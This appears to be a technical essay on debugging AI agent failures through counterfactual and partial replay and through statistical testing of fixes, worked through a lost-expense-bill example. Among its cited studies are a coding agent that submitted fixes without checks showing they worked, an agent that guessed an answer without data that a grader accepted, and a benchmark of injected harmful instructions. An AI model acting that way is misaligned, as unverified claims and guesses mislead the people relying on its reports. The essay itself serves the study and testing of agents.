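Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a researcher who claims that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour should test the claim by running the counterfactual. The researcher should restore a state from the middle of the run, change only the part of the history in question, and let the same agent continue. The researcher should also measure how closely the restored state matches the original. None of the intervention methods that the paper reviews, including the three above that continue a failed run, has a reported measurement of this kind.

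Their main reason is that someone reading finished runs can't tell a cause from something that merely happens alongside the failure. In the bad expense run, a reader might write "the agent didn't check that the item was saved". But if the agent also skips that check in the seven good runs, the label applies to all ten runs and can't explain why only three failed.

Skipping the check may still have contributed to the loss, because a check at step 8 might have revealed the missing bill in time. The developer can find out by restoring the state after step 7 and forcing the agent to look at the list, but not by reading more trajectories. If the agent notices the missing bill and enters it again, skipping the check was one of the causes.

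Failure counts can mislead in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a safety benchmark in which agents receive harmful instructions, and found that 84.9% of the unsafe actions involved instructions delivered in a response from an online service. This figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design, because 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered their instructions that way. It is therefore weak evidence that service responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which includes the value of 1 that would mean no difference.

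The paper lists four useful changes to a history: correcting its errors, attributing the same text to a different source, replacing it with harmless text of the same length, and adding an error. Changing the source can have a large effect. In one study it cites, models corrected a false statement 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from a user, a tool or a memory instead of their own earlier reasoning. The words were identical, so someone who read only the false statement could easily have missed the cause.

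### Cost, side effects and impossible histories

The most obvious objection to redrawing every step is cost. Suppose a run has 318 steps and costs $7.39, the average that Aggarwal and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra on long tasks. Redrawing each step 20 times would take 6,360 continuations, each covering half of the run on average, and would cost about $23,500.

A developer can search more efficiently by starting at the middle step and moving later if any continuations succeed, or earlier if they all fail. This means testing about nine steps with 20 continuations each, or 180 in total. The search works in principle because if redrawing a step can never lead to success, redrawing a later step can't either, since the earlier redraw could by chance repeat all the recorded actions up to the later step. But if success is possible but rare, all 20 continuations can still fail, and the search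 would then wrongly move earlier.

Having a model read the failed run can narrow the search further. In the first table's best result, the model's guess was within two steps of the annotators' answer about 48% of the time. Testing the guess and the two steps on either side takes 100 continuations. If the annotators were right, there is a roughly even chance that those five steps include the one that caused the failure.

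Testing a general claim about agents takes many more runs than finding the cause of one failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sketch an experiment that would run three continuations from each of 288 restored states under each of eight versions of the history, or 6,912 continuations in total. They haven't run it, but they estimate that it could detect differences of eight to ten percentage points. Requiring an experiment like this for every claim would rule out many useful surveys of failures, so it seems more reasonable to let researchers publish untested labels as descriptions and call them causes only after testing them.

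Continuations can also have real consequences. Running 80 of them could submit 80 expense claims or, for an agent working with email, send the same message 80 times. *Causal Agent Replay* leaves tools with side effects out of scope, and its demonstrations use imitation tools. For the expense claim, a private copy of the form prevents real submissions. Without one, the developer may be limited to reading the trajectory, or to asking the model for a new reply at step 7 without carrying out the action.

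Another way to reduce side effects is to stop early. In the expense example, the developer could inspect the list of saved items right after the click and end the continuation there, before the agent submits anything. This also saves five steps, but it would miss cases in which the agent later noticed and repaired the loss.

The third objection is that an edited history may describe something that could never have happened. Suppose the developer restores the machine after step 7 and edits the conversation to say that the hotel bill was saved successfully. The bill is still missing from the screen and database, so the agent's history contradicts what it sees. The agent might stop, start over or ignore the discrepancy, but none of these would show what it would have done after a real save.

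Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge this problem. Editing only the history shows how the agent responds to what it reads while the machine's state stays fixed. This suits questions such as whether a misleading note in the conversation confused the agent. To measure the full effect of losing the bill, the developer has to change the history and the machine together, or go back to before the click and let the agent save the bill properly. Holding back the dialog takes the second approach, so the history still matches the machine's state.

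## Testing a fix against the recorded failure

Now that the developer knows a race between the dialog and the click lost the hotel bill, they can try several fixes. The harness could take another screenshot just before each click and cancel the click if the target has changed. They could also prompt the agent to check the list of saved items before submitting. Or the company could change the form so that "Discard" doesn't work during the dialog's first second.

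A full replay can't test any of these fixes, because every boundary returns what it returned in the bad run. If the repaired harness cancels the click, the replay still supplies the next recorded screenshot, in which the panel has closed. A new prompt can't change the model's replies, because they come from a file. The replay fails exactly as before or, if it compares requests strictly, stops at the first changed request.

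### Running only the changed part

In a partial replay, the recording supplies the lead-up to the failure, and the part the developer changed runs live. Chawla and Koul built Chronicle mainly for this, which they call "cut-point replay". The developer lists the crossings that should run live, and the tool takes the rest from the recording.

They tested it on six small agents, each of which makes a model call, a tool call and another model call. In each recording, the tool does something harmful. One refunds an amount taken from the order number, one emails too many people, and one deletes a production file. Another receives a request to trade about $1,000 of shares but sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Each fix adds a guard to the tool, such as a limit on the value of a trade.

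For the share sale, the replay takes the first model call from the recording, then runs the tool and the second model call live. The test passes if the guard blocks the sale. Chawla and Koul compared this with a test that takes all three calls from the recording.

| Version of the tool | Right verdict | Partial replay | Everything recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | Fail | Fail, 6 of 6 | Fail, 6 of 6 |
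| Guard added | Pass | Pass, 6 of 6 | Fail, 6 of 6 |
| Guard added, harmless rewording | Pass | Pass, 6 of 6 | Fail, 6 of 6 |

The fully recorded test fails every version because it never runs the tool. Partial replay is also fast. All six tests together take 3.6 milliseconds, so a team can run them after every code change.

Chawla and Koul then altered the guards to check whether the tests would detect the changes. They generated 192 versions, each with one small change, such as a different number or ">" replaced by "≥". Partial replay detected 51, and the fully recorded test detected none.

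No test built from these recordings could have detected another 110 changes. For example, if the guard blocks trades above $5,000 and someone changes the limit to $5,001, it still blocks the recorded $190,000 sale. Other changes affected code that the recorded input never reaches. The remaining 31 altered details that the tests deliberately ignore, such as a status label. None of the undetected changes let the recorded harmful action through, so each test protects against a repeat of its own incident. To cover similar incidents, the developer could copy the recording and edit the trade to $4,999, $5,000 and $5,001.

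These results show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would catch a real bug. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, guards and tests together, and they replaced the models with simple programs that always give the same reply. The agents have no loops or retries. They also don't use a screen, which is the most important limit here because a recorded screenshot can't change in response to a new click.

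### Temporal's replay tests

Chawla and Koul adapted the idea from Temporal, a system that lets long-running business processes survive crashes. According to Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK*, the system saves each process's commands and their results. After a crash, it reruns the process's code from the beginning, matches each command against the saved history, and uses the saved results instead of repeating the work. If the code issues a different command, the replay stops.

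Replay can also test a code change. Temporal's *Testing* page recommends downloading the histories of recent processes, replaying them with the new code, and blocking the release if any replay produces an error. This checks that the new code can carry on from old histories, so it catches accidental changes but would also reject a deliberate fix that alters the order of commands. It can also miss errors because, according to a reply in the forum thread *Non Determinism*, replay doesn't check the arguments of an activity, Temporal's term for a step that does outside work. Code that issued the right command with the wrong payment amount could therefore pass.

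For the expense claim, a test like Temporal's would suit the seven good runs. The repaired harness should send the same clicks as before in all seven, unless the screen really changed under the pointer.

### Did the fix work, or did the agent just get another try?

The unrepaired agent completes the expense claim seven times in ten, so if a developer changes the prompt and reruns the failed task once, it may succeed even if the change had no effect.

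*Repair or Resample?* ran 200 web tasks on three multi-agent systems, which produced 536 failures, and had people mark the step where each failed run went wrong. A tool called SymTrace then replayed each run up to the marked step and let it continue live. The same failure recurred in 80.78% of these replays, compared with 67.97% of complete reruns. Most replays reused only two or three steps. Among replays that reused at least nine, the difference in recurrence from complete reruns grew to about 26 percentage points.

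The researchers also compared ways of repairing the failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with no advice | 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun after asking the agent to reflect on its answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with general criticism | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay, then general advice at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay, then general advice at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
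| Replay, then specific advice at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

Reflection and criticism did no better than trying again. Without that comparison, a tester might have credited the advice from those methods with repairs that came from the extra attempts. The specific advice worked much better even though it had only one attempt, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the experiment didn't include general advice at the suspicious step, so it can't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of the specific advice.

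Runs can also succeed by luck. In the study, 54 successful runs were each repeated three times with nothing changed, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. Runs chosen because they succeeded will tend to do worse when repeated, and runs chosen because they failed will tend to do better, even if nobody changes the agent.

A rerun can also pass when the fault hasn't been fixed. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. In the original run, the agent couldn't find the weather data. In a rerun, it still couldn't find the data, but it guessed 30% from general knowledge, and the grader accepted the answer.

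The paper's four conditions for replay, which include deterministic code and a complete recording, guarantee that the replay reproduces the history before the intervention, but they don't recreate changes the agent made to outside systems. If an "item saved" response comes from the recording, no item is added to the real database. Similarly, if steps 1 to 6 of the expense form came from a file, the live side panel would be empty. The developer has to restore a snapshot or repeat those six actions before the form can run live.

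### A change to the harness

Partial replay suits the pre-click check if the recording contains a screenshot from just before the click. The replay supplies everything up to the model's reply at step 7, then runs the new checking code on that screenshot, which shows the dialog covering "Save item". The test passes if the harness doesn't send the click. The test has to end there because the recording has no screenshot of what would happen next. If the recording lacks the pre-click screenshot, the developer needs the private copy of the form, restored to step 7 and running with the recorded delay.

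The developer should first run the test on the old harness and make sure it fails. This step is easy for people or agents to skip. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol fix bugs in 110 coding tasks and saved every check it ran. When they reran the passing checks on the unrepaired code, 46.0% gave no evidence of a fix, almost always because the checks passed there too. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted its fix without a passing check that could distinguish the repaired code from the broken code.

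A test can also be too specific. Among the checks that separated the agent's fix from the buggy code, 26.9% rejected the fix written by the software's developers. A test for the expense claim would have the same problem if it required a click on "Stay signed in", because it would reject a harness that closed the dialog another way.

Fixes often break something else. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which one model edits the harness of a coding agent. Over 18 experiments, its edits fixed 148 tasks in a separate validation set and broke 134. These counts exclude the half of all outcome changes that did not hold up when the researchers reran the task. Only one in ten of the tasks that an edit was meant to fix passed in the next round. The pre-click check could also cause new failures, for example by cancelling every click on a page with a moving progress indicator,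 so the developer should test it on recordings where the click should go through as well.

### A new prompt or model

To test a changed prompt, the developer has to compare the model's live replies to it with live replies to the old prompt. For the instruction to check the saved items, they could restore the machine to just after step 7, when the bill is already gone, and run perhaps 20 continuations with each prompt. If the agent re-enters the bill under the new prompt but not the old one, the instruction helps it recover.

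Those continuations start from a history that the old prompt produced, so complete reruns are still necessary. The new prompt may change the agent's actions from step 1 onward. It may also change the length of the replies, which shifts when the step 7 screenshot is taken relative to the dialog's appearance. If the developer tests only the recorded dialog time, a prompt that fixes nothing could appear to work.

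*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive test called mock replay, which runs a new model or prompt on the old tool results and compares its conclusions at each step with the original ones. This works for an agent that reads logs to diagnose a fault. On a graphical interface, the old screenshots stop being relevant as soon as the new model clicks somewhere else, so mock replay is useful mainly for finding where the two versions first differ.

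### A change to the form

The developer should test a fix for a timing fault at a range of dialog delays, because one delay is not enough to judge it. The delays can be spaced at regular intervals or found by searching over seeds in a simulator. The table uses an assumed normal delay of 2.1 seconds between the screenshot and the click. With the pre-click check, the harness takes its second screenshot at 2.1 seconds and clicks at 2.2.

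| Dialog opens at | No fix | "Discard" disabled for 1 second | Pre-click check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| 1.0 s | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| 1.5 s | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 2.0 s | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 2.15 s | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| 2.5 s | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Share lost, delays from 0 to 7 s | 30% | 16% | 1.4% | 0% |

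Disabling "Discard" for the first second after the dialog opens would not have prevented the recorded failure, because the dialog opened at 0.4 seconds and the click arrived 1.7 seconds later. The pre-click check does prevent it, but creates a short new gap between its screenshot and the delayed click. The two fixes together cover every delay, because "Discard" is still disabled on any dialog that opens during that gap. Testing only at the recorded delay would not have revealed the gap or the reason to combine the fixes.

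### How many successes are enough

By the same calculation as for reruns, nine passes in a row are enough to reject a 30% failure rate at the usual 5% threshold. Wang and colleagues' tool counts a task as fixed after two passes. The expense claim task fails 30% of the time, so a useless fix for it would pass that test 49% of the time.

Nine is too few if the developer has only the original ten runs as evidence of the 30% rate. Fisher's exact test, which allows for the uncertainty in both sets of runs, gives a better answer. If the old version failed three times in ten and the new one never fails in *n* runs, the probability of a split this extreme by chance is

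C(10, 3) / C(10 + *n*, 3)

This probability first drops below 5% at *n* = 16, where it is 120/2,600, or 4.6%. Sixteen successes make an improvement credible but are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%. The developer would need 59 successes to show that the rate is below 5%.

Requiring an unbroken run of successes also tends to reject partial fixes. A new version that fails 10% of the time has only a 19% chance of succeeding 16 times in a row. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 30% to 10% with 80% reliability takes about 62 runs of each version.

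Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, suggests giving each test one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. He also uses sequential testing, which checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. This cut the number of runs by 78% in his experiments. For the expense claim, suppose the developer wants to know whether the failure rate is still 30% or has dropped to 5%. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 5% by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, and each failure divides them by six. With a 5% risk of accepting a useless fix and a 10% risk of rejecting a good one, the developer accepts the fix once the odds reach 18 times their starting value. Ten successes in a row would be enough, while two failures in the first six runs would lead the developer to reject the fix.

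### Comparing the two versions in pairs

The developer can further reduce the number of runs needed by restoring the same step 7 snapshot twice, then running the old version from one copy and the new version from the other. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses this design in a physics simulator, where the two branches have identical pasts and differ only in the change being tested. With a live model, the branches also differ by chance, so the developer needs several pairs of runs.

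McNemar's test uses only pairs in which one version fails and the other succeeds. If the versions were equally good, each such pair would be equally likely to favour either one, and the probability that six pairs would all favour the same version is 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3.1%. In the earlier experiment, the old version lost the bill in every continuation from step 7, so six pairs would be enough if the new version never loses it. Six pairs require 12 continuations of six steps each, or 72 model replies, compared with 192 for 16 complete reruns. The result applies only to this snapshot and dialog time, so the developer still needs to test the range of delays and do some complete reruns.

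The developer chose the original run because it failed, so that run can't be used in a paired comparison of the agent before and after the fix. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that choosing pairs after seeing the results biases the comparison. Both versions also need the same task state and grader.

Pairing complete runs by seed helps when both versions share another cause of failure. Suppose an unrelated server error makes both versions fail on ten of 40 seeds, and the dialog makes only the old version fail on eight more. Comparing the totals, 18 failures against 10, gives a *p*-value of about 0.10. The paired test excludes the ten shared failures and gives 0.008. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that the benefit depends on a positive correlation between the paired results. If a live model makes the two runs diverge early, sharing a seed may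 help very little.

The same test can show whether a fix makes an agent more reliable across many tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues apply it to the tasks solved on every run, comparing the number of tasks a change adds to that group with the number it removes. Small side effects on average scores take many runs to detect. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that it takes about nine full runs of a 500-task coding benchmark to detect a two-point gain, and about 36 to detect a one-point gain.

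### When to retire a recording

A recording of the bad expense run is useful as a test only while the situation it captures can still occur. If the company redesigns the form and moves "Save item" to another page, a replay from stored screenshots will keep passing because they still show the old form. Someone therefore has to compare the recording with the current form from time to time. A small change in colour doesn't matter, but a new layout or a new order of steps usually does.

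The agent's route can also change. A newer model might fill in the whole form with one batch of actions and never open the side panel. Chronicle's count check may then flag the recording for replacement, but it won't detect a new route that the live agent takes in normal use but the test never runs.

The hardest case to spot is a test that no longer reaches the fault. If the company extends its login sessions to eight hours, the dialog never opens during a test on the live form, and any harness passes. The test should check that the dialog was under the pointer when the click was due, and report an invalid run if it wasn't. The developer can also keep a copy of the old harness and run it through the test every month or so, because if it starts to pass, the test has stopped working.

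To replace an outdated recording, the developer should make the old harness fail on the new form, for example by setting the dialog to open 400 milliseconds after the screenshot, and record that run. Recording the task with the repaired harness would probably produce a successful run with no fault in it. If the old harness no longer fails at any delay, the developer can archive the outdated recording and remove the test.
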